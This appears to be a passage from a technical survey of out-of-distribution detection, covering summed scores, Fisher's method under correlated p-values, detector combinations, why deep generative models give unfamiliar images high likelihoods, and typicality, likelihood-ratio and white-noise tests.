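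In *From Zero to Hero*, Ding, Wen and colleagues (2026) report results for outliers of this kind. They trained copies of one neural network on different families of synthetic tables, then tested each copy, kNN and isolation forest on every family. An isolation forest splits the data at random values of random columns and gives high scores to rows that end up alone after few splits. The table gives average AUROCs for three families. In "extreme" outliers, some percentiles move towards 0 or 1, and in "structural" outliers, a causal link between columns is cut or reversed.

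| Detector | Dependence | Extreme | Structural |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network trained on dependence outliers | 0.994 | 0.813 | 0.759 |
| Network trained on Gaussian mixtures | 0.862 | 0.902 | 0.979 |
| kNN | 0.849 | 0.890 | 0.980 |
| Isolation forest | 0.677 | 0.776 | 0.964 |

The forest's score is not a sum over columns, since one path can split on several columns, but each split uses only one. It did worst on the dependence outliers. The network's score of 0.994 shows that a detector can find these outliers once it has learned their pattern. But the network did much worse on the other families, so it had learned to detect a particular kind of outlier.

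The structural outliers change the relations between columns, yet even the forest detects nearly all of them, probably because changing a causal link usually changes marginals too. For example, if a column is the sum of its cause and independent noise, cutting the link removes the cause's share of the column's variance. Shifts that change the dependence between columns but leave every marginal intact may therefore be rarer in practice than broken relations between columns.

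ADBench's real datasets probably make summed scores look more effective than they are in general. Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues argue that most outliers in these datasets resemble Gaussian noise added to every feature, which would explain why plain kNN ranks near the top. Such noise shifts every marginal, and a sum can combine the evidence from all of them. This may also help explain why Li, Zhao and colleagues reported that ECOD beat eleven established detectors across 30 benchmark datasets.

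One of the strongest methods in *MACRODATA* also adds up terms. It uses TabPFN, a network pretrained to make predictions on tables, to predict each column from the others, and averages the prediction errors. It ranked third of the fourteen methods in average precision, behind the network from *From Zero to Hero* and an ensemble of Gaussian mixtures, while isolation forest came twelfth. Each term depends on the whole row, so a pregnant male would produce a large error in both the sex and pregnancy columns. The method needs one round of prediction per column, which makes it slower than the other pretrained networks.

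### Fisher's method and correlated p-values

Adding up is also a common way to combine several scores for the same input. The scores may have different units, so a natural first step is to turn each into a p-value, the probability that an ID input would score at least as high. Fisher's method then combines n p-values into

T = −2 Σᵢ log pᵢ.

If the p-values are independent and uniform for ID inputs, Fisher's statistic T follows a chi-squared distribution with 2n degrees of freedom, which gives the threshold for any false-alarm rate. ECOD's right-tail sum is half of T when each Rⱼ is used as a p-value.

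Positive correlation does not change the mean of T, but it makes large values more common. With ten p-values, the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate is 31.4. If all ten are copies of one p-value p, then T = −20 log p, which exceeds 31.4 whenever p is below 0.208, so the detector flags 21% of ID inputs. *A Method for Combining Non-Independent, One-Sided Tests of Significance* (Brown, 1975) gives an approximation, based on the variance of T, for p-values that are correlated but not identical. The middle row below uses it for ten normal scores in which every pair has a correlation of 0.3.

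| Ten p-values | Intended rate 5% | Intended rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 5% | 0.1% |
| Correlation of 0.3 | about 15% | about 3.5% |
| Identical | 21% | 10% |

Correlation raises the false-alarm rate by a larger factor at strict thresholds. When the intended rate is one false alarm in a thousand, a modest correlation produces about 35 times as many.

An engineer can correct the threshold without modelling the correlation by computing T for held-out ID inputs and setting the threshold at its 95th percentile. This gives a false-alarm rate close to 5% whatever the dependence between the p-values, provided there are enough held-out inputs to estimate the percentile and the ID inputs met in use resemble them. Benchmarks that report AUROC do not test any particular threshold, so a good AUROC for a summed score is no evidence that its independence assumption holds or that thresholds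 computed from that assumption are reliable.

### Several statistics from one generative model

A generative model yields other numbers for an input besides the log-likelihood. A normalising flow gives the density of the latent vector and the volume term separately, and a variational autoencoder gives a reconstruction error and a KL penalty. *Density of States Estimation for Out of Distribution Detection* (Morningstar, Ham and colleagues, 2021) computes several such statistics for the training inputs, estimates their distribution, and flags inputs whose statistics are rare. Like a typicality test, this method can flag an input whose likelihood is too high.

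The method leaves open how to estimate the density, and this choice determines whether the score accounts for dependence between the statistics. A kernel density estimate places a small bump on each training value and adds up the bumps. Fitting one to each statistic separately and multiplying the results is equivalent to summing log densities, which ignores dependence. Morningstar and colleagues also used a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the training data. With the usual Gaussian kernel, it compares whole vectors of statistics, so it can flag an input whose statistics are each ordinary but unusual in combination. In a flow, for example, a typical latent density and a typical volume term might never occur together in training.

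Dauncey and colleagues apply the summing approach to over a thousand statistics. They compute the gradient of an input's log-likelihood with respect to the model's parameters, which measures how strongly the input would change the model if training continued on it. Training should leave this gradient small for familiar inputs, so a large gradient suggests an OOD input. They treat each layer's gradient norm as a separate feature because the norms differ by orders of magnitude, and a single overall norm would mostly reflect the few largest.

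The detector approximates an ideal measure of a gradient's size, which weights the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix. This matrix describes how the gradients of different parameters vary together, and storing it for a Glow model with about 44 million parameters would take about 7,700 terabytes. In the small pieces that Dauncey and colleagues could compute, the diagonal entries were about five times as large as the others on average. They replaced each layer's part of the matrix with a multiple of the identity, so the measure for each layer depends only on the squared norm of its gradient. In theory, the logarithm of this squared norm should be roughly normally distributed for ID inputs. They estimated a mean and a variance for each layer from held-out data and scored an input by the negative log-density of its log norms under the product of these normal distributions.

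The layers are not independent. The log-norms of adjacent layers were strongly correlated, though the correlation faded quickly with distance. The product still performed well. Dauncey and colleagues trained Glow on each of five image datasets and tested it against the other four, for a total of twenty pairings. For single images, the summed score had a higher AUROC than the typicality test on seventeen pairings, and averaged 0.85 compared with 0.73 for typicality. With diffusion models, each method had the higher AUROC on ten pairings, and the averages were closer, at 0.73 for the sum and 0.70 for typicality. Dauncey and colleagues suggest that Glow benefits from having more layers, with 1,353 compared with 276 in the diffusion model.

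With a Glow model trained on ImageNet32, a varied collection of small photographs, the detector had an AUROC of 0.30 on celebrity faces, well below chance. The typicality test scored 0.29 on the same pairing. Both methods also did poorly with a variational autoencoder that generated unconvincing images, so the quality of the underlying model mattered more than how the detector combined its statistics.

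In an appendix they replaced the normal densities with two-sided p-values and combined them by Fisher's method. The average AUROC on Glow fell from 0.85 to 0.79. They suggest that the density works better when adjacent layers are correlated, but both versions add up one term per layer and assume the layers are independent. The versions differ in how quickly a layer's term grows as its norm departs from the average. Almost half of the total gap comes from a single pairing, traffic signs against the ImageNet32 model, where the AUROC fell from 0.997 to 0.448.

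The experiment shows that many weak features can beat one likelihood even when a detector ignores their correlations. It did not test whether ignoring them was the best choice, because the benchmark did not include a version of the detector that fits a single normal distribution with correlations between layers.

### Combining finished detectors

Novello, Prudent and colleagues (2024) tested the independence assumption more closely in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods*. They took 28 existing scores for image classifiers and looked for small sets that work better than any single score. One of their combination rules rescales each score to a value uᵢ between 0 and 1, passes these values through a copula fitted to ID data, and flags inputs with a high result.

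For pairs of scores they chose the Frank copula, which has one parameter for the strength of dependence. For larger sets they were surprised to find that the best choice was the independent copula, which multiplies the uᵢ. The only other copula they considered that applies to more than two scores is the normal copula, which uses a full correlation matrix. So in effect, ignoring the correlations worked better than estimating them, although the paper does not give the size of the difference.

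It does give results for the empirical joint distribution, a rule that assumes nothing about how the scores depend on one another. This rule computes the share of ID inputs whose scores are all no higher than the new input's corresponding scores. The table compares the two rules for sets of up to four scores, which a search selected separately for each rule. Near-OOD images resemble the training classes more than far-OOD images do.

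| Training data and OOD inputs | Best single score | Independent copula | Empirical joint distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 0.907 | 0.907 | 0.907 |
| CIFAR-10, far | 0.933 | 0.968 | 0.961 |
| CIFAR-100, near | 0.804 | 0.806 | 0.806 |
| CIFAR-100, far | 0.866 | 0.907 | 0.893 |
| ImageNet-200, near | 0.838 | 0.851 | 0.856 |
| ImageNet-200, far | 0.930 | 0.958 | 0.953 |

The product was slightly better on far-OOD inputs, and the two performed similarly on near-OOD inputs. Scores that duplicate one another add little, so the search tends to favour complementary scores, for which the independence assumption is less wrong. The search also used examples of the OOD data. When Novello and colleagues used other images instead to shortlist the sets of scores, the gain on far-OOD inputs for ImageNet-200 disappeared.

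Multiplying the uᵢ and applying Fisher's method both amount to summing logarithms under the same independence assumption, but they can flag different inputs. For example, if one input has percentiles of 0.99 and 0.50 on two scores and another has 0.72 on both, the products are 0.495 and 0.518, so the copula rule ranks the second input as more anomalous. Fisher's method, which uses 1 − uᵢ as the p-value, gives 10.6 and 5.1, so it ranks the first as more anomalous. One extreme score is enough to make Fisher's statistic large, but the product is large only if every percentile is high.

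*CORE* (Yang, Kim and Bahk, 2026) adds up just two scores, designed to fail on different inputs. It splits the activation vector of a classifier's last hidden layer into the part along the weights of the predicted class and the remainder. One score, the energy, measures confidence and is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the class outputs. The other is the cosine between the remainder and its average direction for training inputs of that class. CORE standardises both scores on ID data before adding them, and a high sum indicates an ID input.

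Across five pairings of classifier and training data, the average AUROC was 0.806 for the energy alone, 0.813 for the cosine alone and 0.849 for their sum. The sum beat both components in all five pairings and had the highest average of the seventeen detectors compared. However, ComboOOD, another combination, was clearly better on the two classifiers trained on CIFAR-100.

Yang and colleagues call the two scores approximately independent because they come from orthogonal parts of the activation vector, but orthogonal parts can still be statistically dependent. The length of one part could easily vary with the direction of the other. The energy also uses the weights of every class, so it is not confined to one part. The correlations were weak but not zero, at 0.30 and 0.40 in the two settings they plotted. At that level, Fisher's method with a threshold computed for independent p-values would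 raise too many false alarms.

They say the sum works well because it flags an input if either score is anomalous. Their comparison only partly supports this. A soft minimum of the two standardised scores, which follows that rule more literally, averaged 0.838, while the maximum, which flags an input only if both scores are low, averaged 0.827. The sum beat both, probably because it can also flag inputs whose scores are both only slightly low.

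Two scores with low correlation can still combine poorly. ComboOOD adds two distance-based scores whose correlation was −0.06 in one setting, but one of them had an AUROC of 0.50 and contributed only noise. In the same setting, the two scores combined by the detector NNGuide had a correlation of 0.75, so the second largely repeats the first.

### Why a false independence assumption can still win

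Part of the answer is the number of quantities to estimate. The product of normals for Glow's 1,353 layers needs a mean and a variance for each layer, or 2,706 numbers. A joint normal distribution with correlated layers also needs 914,628 covariances. If there are fewer held-out inputs than layers, the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse, so the joint density cannot be computed without further assumptions.

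Errors in the estimated correlations can harm detection more than accounting for the correlations helps it. In the previous section's example, the means of 100 independent normal features all move from 0 to 0.2 under Q, and the plain sum of the features has an AUROC of 0.92. The true correlations are zero, so weighting the features by an estimated covariance matrix only adds noise. If an engineer knows the direction of the shift but estimates the matrix from 125 training inputs, the AUROC is only about 0.74. With 1,000 inputs it reaches 0.91.

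Bickel and Levina (2004), in *Some Theory for Fisher's Linear Discriminant Function*, proved a related result for telling two normally distributed classes apart. When features greatly outnumber training examples, a classifier that estimates the full covariance matrix can do no better than guessing, while one that assumes the features are independent can still do well even if they are correlated.

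Ignoring a real correlation can also be harmless. Suppose that two standardised scores are normal with a correlation of 0.35, about the level in CORE, and that OOD inputs shift both by one standard deviation without changing their variances or correlation. Either score alone has an AUROC of 0.76, and their sum has 0.81. No other combination does better, because the two scores are interchangeable and the best weights must be equal. The sum would reach 0.84 if the correlation were zero, so the correlation makes the second score less useful, but modelling the correlation would not recover the loss.

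The argument assumes that the shift changes the marginals, as most shifts in these benchmarks do. OOD images generally have larger gradient norms and lower confidence. Having few parameters to estimate would not help detect a shift in dependence alone.

Even when the marginals shift, equal weights can be a poor choice. If OOD inputs shift one of the two scores by a full standard deviation and the other by only 0.2, the sum has an AUROC of 0.70, lower than that of the better score alone. An engineer without examples of OOD data cannot easily tell which score to drop. Novello and colleagues found that combining more than four of their 28 scores brought no improvement and sometimes lowered the AUROC.

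## Likelihoods from deep generative models

In experiments, deep generative models often give higher likelihoods to unfamiliar kinds of image than to the images they were trained on. This happens even though they can learn how the pixels of an image vary together, which should avoid the main weakness of a sum over pixels. Much of the analysis of this failure uses normalising flows, whose exact likelihood splits into two parts.

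### The two parts of a flow's likelihood

A normalising flow's log-likelihood is the sum of the log-density of the latent vector, log p(z), and the log-determinant, or volume term. If the prior (the distribution prescribed for z) consists of independent standard normals, log p(z) is a constant minus half the sum of the squared latents. This sum scores each latent separately and ignores correlations between them. Its average is therefore the same for OOD images as under the prior if their latents have mean squares of 1, even if those latents are strongly correlated.

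Glow's volume term adds up the logarithms of stretching factors, along with some constants. In each coupling layer, a network reads half of the coordinates and computes a stretching factor for each of the others. Unlike the terms of the sum above, each factor can depend on many pixels at once, so the volume term can respond to unusual combinations of pixel values. But training only raises the likelihood of training images, so an unusual combination could raise or lower the volume term.

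### Higher likelihoods for unfamiliar images

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow on CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles) and tested it on SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They also trained Glow on Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing) and tested it on MNIST (handwritten digits). The table gives their results in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 log-likelihood divided by the number of pixel values, so lower figures mean higher likelihoods.

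| Training data | Training images | Test images of the same kind | OOD images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) |

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the log-likelihood gap between its test images and SVHN adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. The whole distribution of SVHN likelihoods lay higher, so a few extreme images did not cause the gap. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) reports an AUROC below 0.1 for this pairing.

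The same thing happened with a variational autoencoder and with PixelCNN, an autoregressive model. Averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models made almost no difference, and stopping training early would not have helped, since SVHN had the higher likelihood throughout training. However, a Glow model trained on SVHN instead did not give CIFAR-10 images higher likelihoods than SVHN images.

Nalisnick and colleagues then looked at the two parts separately. The latent part was slightly lower for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, as a detector would need, but the volume term was higher and outweighed it. The volume term therefore seemed responsible, so they trained a constant-volume version of Glow, in which that term is the same for every image. SVHN still had the higher likelihood. Only the sum of squared latents varies between images in that model, so this sum was ranking the images in the wrong order.

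Newer generators have the same problem, including diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in small steps. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10, and it also gave higher likelihoods to SVHN than to CIFAR-10.

### The typicality test

A region of high density can contain very few samples if it is small. For 3,072 independent standard normals, the density is highest at the origin, but nearly all samples lie in a thin shell about √3072, or 55, away from it. This shell is called the typical set. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick et al., 2019) suggests that images of house numbers similarly occupy a region of high density and small volume under the CIFAR-10 model, which would explain why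 the model never generated anything like them. The Fashion-MNIST model also never generated an all-black image, although that image had the highest density of any input tested.

They therefore proposed to flag likelihoods that are unusual in either direction. Their test judges a batch of M images, where M can be 1:

1. Average −log p(x) over the training images. This estimates the entropy of the model, and worked better than averaging over images that the model generated.
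2. Draw many batches of M images, with replacement, from held-out ID images. For each batch, average −log p(x) and record how far this is from the training average.
3. Set the threshold at the 99th percentile of these distances.
4. Compute the same distance for a new batch, and flag the batch if the distance exceeds the threshold.

An engineer can complete the first three steps in advance, so testing a new batch takes little more than computing M likelihoods.

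With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of SVHN batches of size two and all batches of size ten, with about 1% false alarms. Results were similar for ImageNet batches. With Glow trained on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 was much harder to detect, and the test flagged 20% of batches of ten and 74% of batches of 25.

The test failed on some pairs of datasets. It flagged only about 20% of batches from CIFAR-100, a set of similar photographs in a hundred classes, even with 150 images per batch. When the model was trained on celebrity faces, CIFAR-10 images had an average likelihood closer to the training average than held-out faces did. With PixelCNN trained on Fashion-MNIST, the test flagged 1% of batches of 25 images from notMNIST, a set of printed letters. A kernel test that used the same model to compare these images with training images flagged every batch, so the images contained evidence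 of the shift that their likelihoods did not capture.

A variant of the test uses only the latent vector and measures how far its length is from √n. With Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST, this variant flagged none of the MNIST batches, even with 25 images per batch, while the test on the full likelihood flagged every batch of ten images. Nalisnick and colleagues suggest that the full-likelihood test benefited from information in the volume term.

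A system that has to judge each input as it arrives can't use batches. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) applies the test to single images, using a likelihood bound from a new kind of diffusion model. It reports significant gains on SVHN and on images of one constant colour.

### Two ways to defeat likelihood tests

Zhang and colleagues showed that OOD images can pass these tests after simple changes that leave them recognisable. In their first experiment, they trained Glow on Fashion-MNIST with a prior over 768 latent coordinates, encoded OOD images, and rescaled each latent vector to length √768. The decoded images looked much like the originals.

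After rescaling, every latent vector has squared coordinates that sum to exactly 768, so its log-density under the prior is −1,089.7, the average for samples from the prior. A typicality test on the latents gives these vectors a score of zero, so they appear less anomalous than almost any real training image. Rescaling changes only a vector's length, so its direction, which the sum of squares ignores, must carry most of the information about what the picture shows.

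The second manipulation changes the contrast of the OOD images until their likelihoods under the model match those of ID images. It requires no access to the model's parameters. The table gives the AUROC of the typicality test on the full likelihood, with batches of ten images, before and after the contrast change.

| Training data | OOD images | Contrast multiplied by | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
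| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.0 | 0.999 | 0.272 |
| CIFAR-10 | Celebrity faces | 0.3 | 1.000 | 0.235 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 1.000 | 0.250 |
| Fashion-MNIST | notMNIST | 0.005 | 0.871 | 0.238 |

Values this far below 0.5 mean that the altered images were usually closer to the training average than real test images were. Some of the changes are extreme, such as a 200-fold reduction in contrast, which few cameras would produce. But doubling the contrast of a house number is an ordinary change, and it also made the test fail.

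### Explanations for the high likelihoods

The first explanation, from the 2018 paper, was that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same mean pixel values but less variance. For the constant-volume Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues approximated the difference in average log-likelihood as a sum over colour channels of a positive weight times CIFAR-10's variance minus SVHN's. Summed over pixel positions, the channel variances were 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10 and 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN, so the formula predicts higher likelihoods for SVHN whatever the weights are. They also confirmed that making images greyer, which reduces their variance, raises their likelihoods.

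They called the approximation crude. It includes only the variances of individual pixels, but the covariances between pixels generally matter too if the network mixes pixels.

A broader version of this explanation appeals to image complexity. If the model fits P well, Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem's formula implies that the average log-likelihood of ID images exceeds that of OOD images by

KL(Q‖P) + H(Q) − H(P).

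The ordering is therefore wrong when the OOD images have lower entropy than the training images by more than the KL divergence. Smooth images have low entropy because their neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. A model trained on photographs learns that neighbouring pixels tend to match, so it gives high likelihoods to images in which they match more closely. The same effect occurred with the hundred normal features when their correlations rose from 0.1 to 0.2.

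Kim and Yoon tested the role of entropy by adding random noise to SVHN images. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10 or celebrity faces, the AUROC rose towards 1 once the noise had a standard deviation above about 0.01. OOD inputs are not labelled in deployment, so they set the amount of noise by comparing each image with stored training images, using features from a pre-trained network. The less similar an image was to its closest match, the more noise they added before computing the likelihood.

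This worked on all ten dataset pairs they tried, and about as well when they gave the flow only the noise, without the image. Kim and Yoon conclude that entropy, not image content, governs the likelihood. The experiment supports this, but it also means that the flow added little to detection. In the noise-only version, the likelihood depends on the image only through the similarity score, so a detector could use that score directly.

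A different objection applies even to a perfect model. In *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020), Le Lan and Dinh point out that an invertible change of coordinates, such as recoding the colours of a photograph, can change how inputs rank by density without altering any information about them. They argue that a detector therefore needs explicit prior knowledge about which differences matter.

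Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, reply that no change of coordinates can give a positive density to an input whose density is zero. If images of house numbers have zero density under the true CIFAR-10 distribution, a perfect model would separate them from CIFAR-10 images in any coordinates. This is correct, but it does not apply to trained flows, which normally give every image a positive density.

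They attribute the high likelihoods to estimation error instead. In their example, P is uniform over a million possible images, and the OOD images come from a separate set of 10,000. A model moves 1% of the probability from the first set to the second. Each OOD image then has probability 10⁻⁶, slightly more than the 0.99 × 10⁻⁶ of each ID image. Yet 99% of the images the model generates are ID, and its average log-likelihood on ID images is only 0.01 nats below the best possible. With 100 OOD images, moving 0.01% of the probability is enough to give them higher likelihoods than the ID images. A good held-out likelihood and convincing samples are therefore poor evidence that a model will detect OOD images.

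The example matches real datasets if OOD images occupy a much smaller volume than ID images, which is plausible because there are far more textured images than smooth ones. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) makes a similar argument about models that cannot represent P. If data cluster tightly around −1 and 1, the best-fitting normal distribution has a mean of 0, so its density is highest where there are no data.

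Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath also object to the explanation based on typical sets. Consider 100 flips of a coin that lands heads 75% of the time. The typical set consists of sequences with about 75 heads, so it excludes the sequence of 100 heads, which is about 850 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with 75 heads. Replacing one of those sequences with the all-heads sequence gives a set of the same size and slightly higher probability, so small size and high probability are not reasons to prefer the typical set. They think the typicality test works by compensating for estimation error, since wrongly inflated likelihoods end up far from the training average.

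They also argue that if house numbers do have positive probability under the true distribution, no detector could separate them perfectly from CIFAR-10. However, the unavoidable error could be far too small to notice.

The strongest evidence for estimation error comes from retraining. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath trained an autoregressive model to assign lower likelihood to particular OOD images, and its likelihood on ID images did not fall. Models that fit the ID images equally well without the problem therefore exist, but ordinary training does not produce them. Flows, autoregressive models, autoencoders and diffusion models all err in the same direction, which suggests a shared bias towards simple images. If so, complexity and estimation error are parts of one explanation. However, nobody can test whether the true CIFAR-10 distribution excludes house numbers, and *Resultant* (2024) still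 describes the fundamental reasons for the failure as unresolved.

Zhang and colleagues address the narrower question of why a flow never generates OOD images, even when the latents of those images lie at the typical radius. A flow preserves KL divergence, so if OOD images differ greatly from training images, their latents differ just as much from the training latents. A well-fitted model keeps the training latents close to the prior, so the OOD latents must be far from it. Part of that divergence can be total correlation. They could not estimate total correlation reliably in so many dimensions, so they measured correlations instead, and the OOD latents were more correlated than the ID latents in every pair of datasets they tried. Independent normals very rarely produce vectors in the directions where such correlated latents tend to lie.

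They also fitted a normal distribution to the latents of notMNIST under the CIFAR-10 model. Samples from it decoded to blurred images in the style of the letters. The fitted distribution had a different mean as well as different correlations, so this experiment does not isolate the effect of dependence. A detector can use correlations between latents, for example by testing a single latent vector for departures from white noise, but these correlations do not explain why the likelihoods are high.

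### No detector beats chance against every alternative

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath prove that for any detector of single inputs, there is some Q against which it does no better than chance, even if it uses perfect knowledge of P.

Suppose that many inputs share each value of the detector's score s(x). We can construct a distribution Q by drawing an input from P and replacing it with an input that has the same score, chosen with different probabilities from the ones P gives to those inputs. Q differs from P, but the replacement never changes a score, so the scores have the same distribution under both. Every threshold therefore flags the same share of inputs from Q as from P, and the AUROC is 0.5.

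The construction fails if almost every input has a unique score, but a single number computed from thousands of pixels will usually be the same for many inputs.

In their illustration, P consists of two independent standard normal features, and Q flips the sign of the second feature whenever the two signs differ, so the signs always agree under Q. The density under P depends only on the distance from the origin, which the flip leaves unchanged, so neither the likelihood nor the typicality test can separate P from Q. Each feature is still standard normal under Q, but the two are now dependent, with a correlation of about 0.64. Flagging inputs whose signs agree gives an AUROC of 0.75, the highest possible for this Q, but only 0.25 against a Q whose signs always differ.

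Each detector fails for some Q, but for any particular Q that differs from P, at least one detector, the likelihood ratio, does better than chance. A claim that one detector is better than another therefore only makes sense for a stated set of alternative distributions.

### Dividing out the background

Ren, Liu and colleagues, in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2019), attribute the high likelihoods of OOD images to background pixels. Most of an MNIST image is black, and a model trained on Fashion-MNIST assigns black pixels high probability, so they dominate the total likelihood. To correct for this, they train two autoregressive models, one on the original images, which gives p(x), and one on images with added noise, which gives p₀(x). The score is log p(x) − log p₀(x), and a low value indicates an OOD image.

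*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) writes out the reasoning. If an image consists of a background B and a semantic part F, such as the object, and both models treat these as independent, then

log p(x) − log p₀(x) = [log p(B) − log p₀(B)] + [log p(F) − log p₀(F)].

The method assumes that the noise damages the semantic part more than the background. Both models then learn nearly the same background, so the background terms nearly cancel and the ratio depends almost entirely on the semantic part. For Fashion-MNIST against MNIST, the AUROC rose from 0.091 with the plain likelihood to 0.996 with the ratio.

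The independence assumption is false even for these images. The black pixels trace the outline of the garment, so the background alone can distinguish trousers from a bag. But an autoregressive model does not need the assumption. By the chain rule, the score is a sum over pixels:

log p(x) − log p₀(x) = Σᵢ log [p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) / p₀(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)].

We can group these terms into background and semantic pixels even if the two groups are dependent, because each term is already conditioned on the earlier pixels. The background terms cancel if both models predict the background pixels equally well. Fashion-MNIST is a favourable case because its plain black backgrounds make this condition easy to meet.

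Independence matters when an OOD image shows a familiar object in the wrong setting. Suppose 45% of training images show a cow on grass, 45% a boat on water, 5% a cow on water and 5% a boat on grass. If both models treated object and setting as independent, each would give all four combinations a probability of 0.25, and the ratio would always be 1. If the first model learns the pairing but the noise prevents the second from learning it, the ratio is 1.8 for a cow on grass and 0.2 for a cow on water. If both models learn the pairing, the ratio is 1 again. So the detector can only flag a cow on water if the noise destroys the link between object and setting.

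Other researchers have replaced the noisy model with a general image compressor or a generative model trained on a broad collection of images. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath note that such a reference may help because its estimation errors match those of the first model and cancel them. But the gains can be fragile. When Zhang and colleagues re-implemented the compressor method with the standard Glow model, they could not match its published results. They also report that changing the contrast affects likelihood ratios.

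### Likelihoods of learned representations

If smoothness, background and other low-level properties of pixels cause the problem, one option is to model features of the image instead of its pixels. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues use a pre-trained encoder, a network that turns each image into a vector of a few hundred to a few thousand features. They then train a diffusion model on the vectors of ID images and use it to compute the joint likelihood of a new image's vector. With an encoder trained to classify CIFAR-10, this likelihood separated SVHN from CIFAR-10 much better than the likelihood of the pixels did.

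Further tests of the approach used ImageNet as the training data and four OOD datasets. The table gives the average AUROC for three encoders trained without labels. The Residual method scores a vector by the length of its component outside the main directions of variation in the training data.

| Encoder | Likelihood | kNN | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.638 | 0.666 | 0.655 |
| DINO | 0.872 | 0.873 | 0.900 |
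| DINOv2 | 0.932 | 0.931 | 0.922 |

The choice of encoder mattered far more than the choice of score. With MAE, all three scores were below chance on iNaturalist, a set of photographs of plants and animals, and the likelihood had an AUROC of 0.41. So the reversal can also occur outside pixel space. With DINOv2, the likelihood did well, but modelling the full joint density gained almost nothing over kNN, which uses the distance to nearby training vectors. DINOv2 was also trained on 142 million images, while the other two encoders used the roughly one million in ImageNet, and its training data may have included images similar to the OOD ones.

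Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues conclude that likelihood is not inherently flawed as a score. Their results support this for good encoders, and they fit Le Lan and Dinh's argument that detection needs prior knowledge, which here comes from the encoder's training. The method also needs little compute, as the diffusion model trains in about 12 minutes on one graphics card.

*Towards a Certificate of Trust* (2025) adds a classifier's predicted label to the input of the generative model and computes the likelihood of image and label together. In a CIFAR-10 test with trucks as the OOD class, the classifier was rarely confident in a wrong label. When it was, as with one of the trucks, the joint likelihood was still much lower than for images with a confident correct label. The joint likelihood can thus be low when an ordinary image is paired with an ordinary label that doesn't match it, although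 the evidence here comes from inspecting examples.

*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) points out that most of these methods still reduce the model's output to one or a few numbers. A probabilistic circuit computes a joint likelihood by combining many small distributions through weighted sums and products. The paper proposes keeping the likelihood at every node of the circuit, for a whole batch of inputs, so that a detector can use differences that don't show in the final likelihood.

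## Testing a single input for unexpected correlation

To estimate the correlation between two features, we can multiply their standardised values and average the products over many inputs. A single input gives only one product. If its two values are 1.2 and 0.9, the product is 1.08, and independent normal features give a product at least that large about 9% of the time. A small colour image with 3,072 pixel values has about 4.7 million pairs of features, so one image cannot determine all their correlations.

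A more sophisticated score does not avoid this problem in general. Suppose that the features are independent standard normals under P, and that Q is a normal distribution whose directions of high and low variance could point anywhere. Averaged over these orientations, inputs from both P and Q are equally likely to point in any direction. Only an input's length can then help distinguish Q from P, and the sum of squares already measures this.

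Testing a single input requires assuming some structure in advance, and the most useful assumption is that the same correlation recurs at many positions. A 32-by-32 greyscale image, for example, contains 992 pairs of vertically adjacent pixels. If every pair has the same correlation, averaging the product of the two pixel values over all the pairs gives a fairly precise estimate of it from one image. Splitting a latent vector into groups and treating the groups as repeated observations relies on a similar assumption.

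### The white noise test

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, treat the d pixel values of an image as a sequence and apply a test from time-series analysis. Neighbouring pixels are correlated in ID images too, so they first replace each value with the residual left after subtracting a prediction made from the earlier values. One version predicts each value with a weighted sum of the earlier ones, using weights computed from the covariance matrix of ID images. Another uses the mean prediction of an autoregressive network. They then divide each residual by its standard deviation.

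For ID images, perfect predictions of either kind leave residuals that are white noise, with mean 0, variance 1 and no correlation between them. The network's residuals are uncorrelated because an earlier residual depends only on earlier values, and given those values, the later residual averages zero, so the product of the two also averages zero. White noise is a weaker requirement than independence. The network also only has to predict the mean of each pixel correctly, whereas a likelihood depends on the whole predicted distribution.

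On OOD images the predictions leave more structure behind. Wang and colleagues show residuals of celebrity photographs in which the faces are easier to make out when the network was trained on CIFAR-10 than when it was trained on faces. To measure this structure, the test estimates the autocorrelation at each chosen lag l, which is the correlation between residuals l places apart:

ρ̂ₗ = [T₁T₁₊ₗ + T₂T₂₊ₗ + … + T_{d−l}T_d] / (d − l),

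where T₁, …, T_d are the residuals. The Box–Pierce statistic adds up the squares:

Q_BP = d × (sum of ρ̂ₗ² over the chosen lags).

A high value indicates an OOD input. The score is collective, because every ρ̂ₗ contains products of two residuals.

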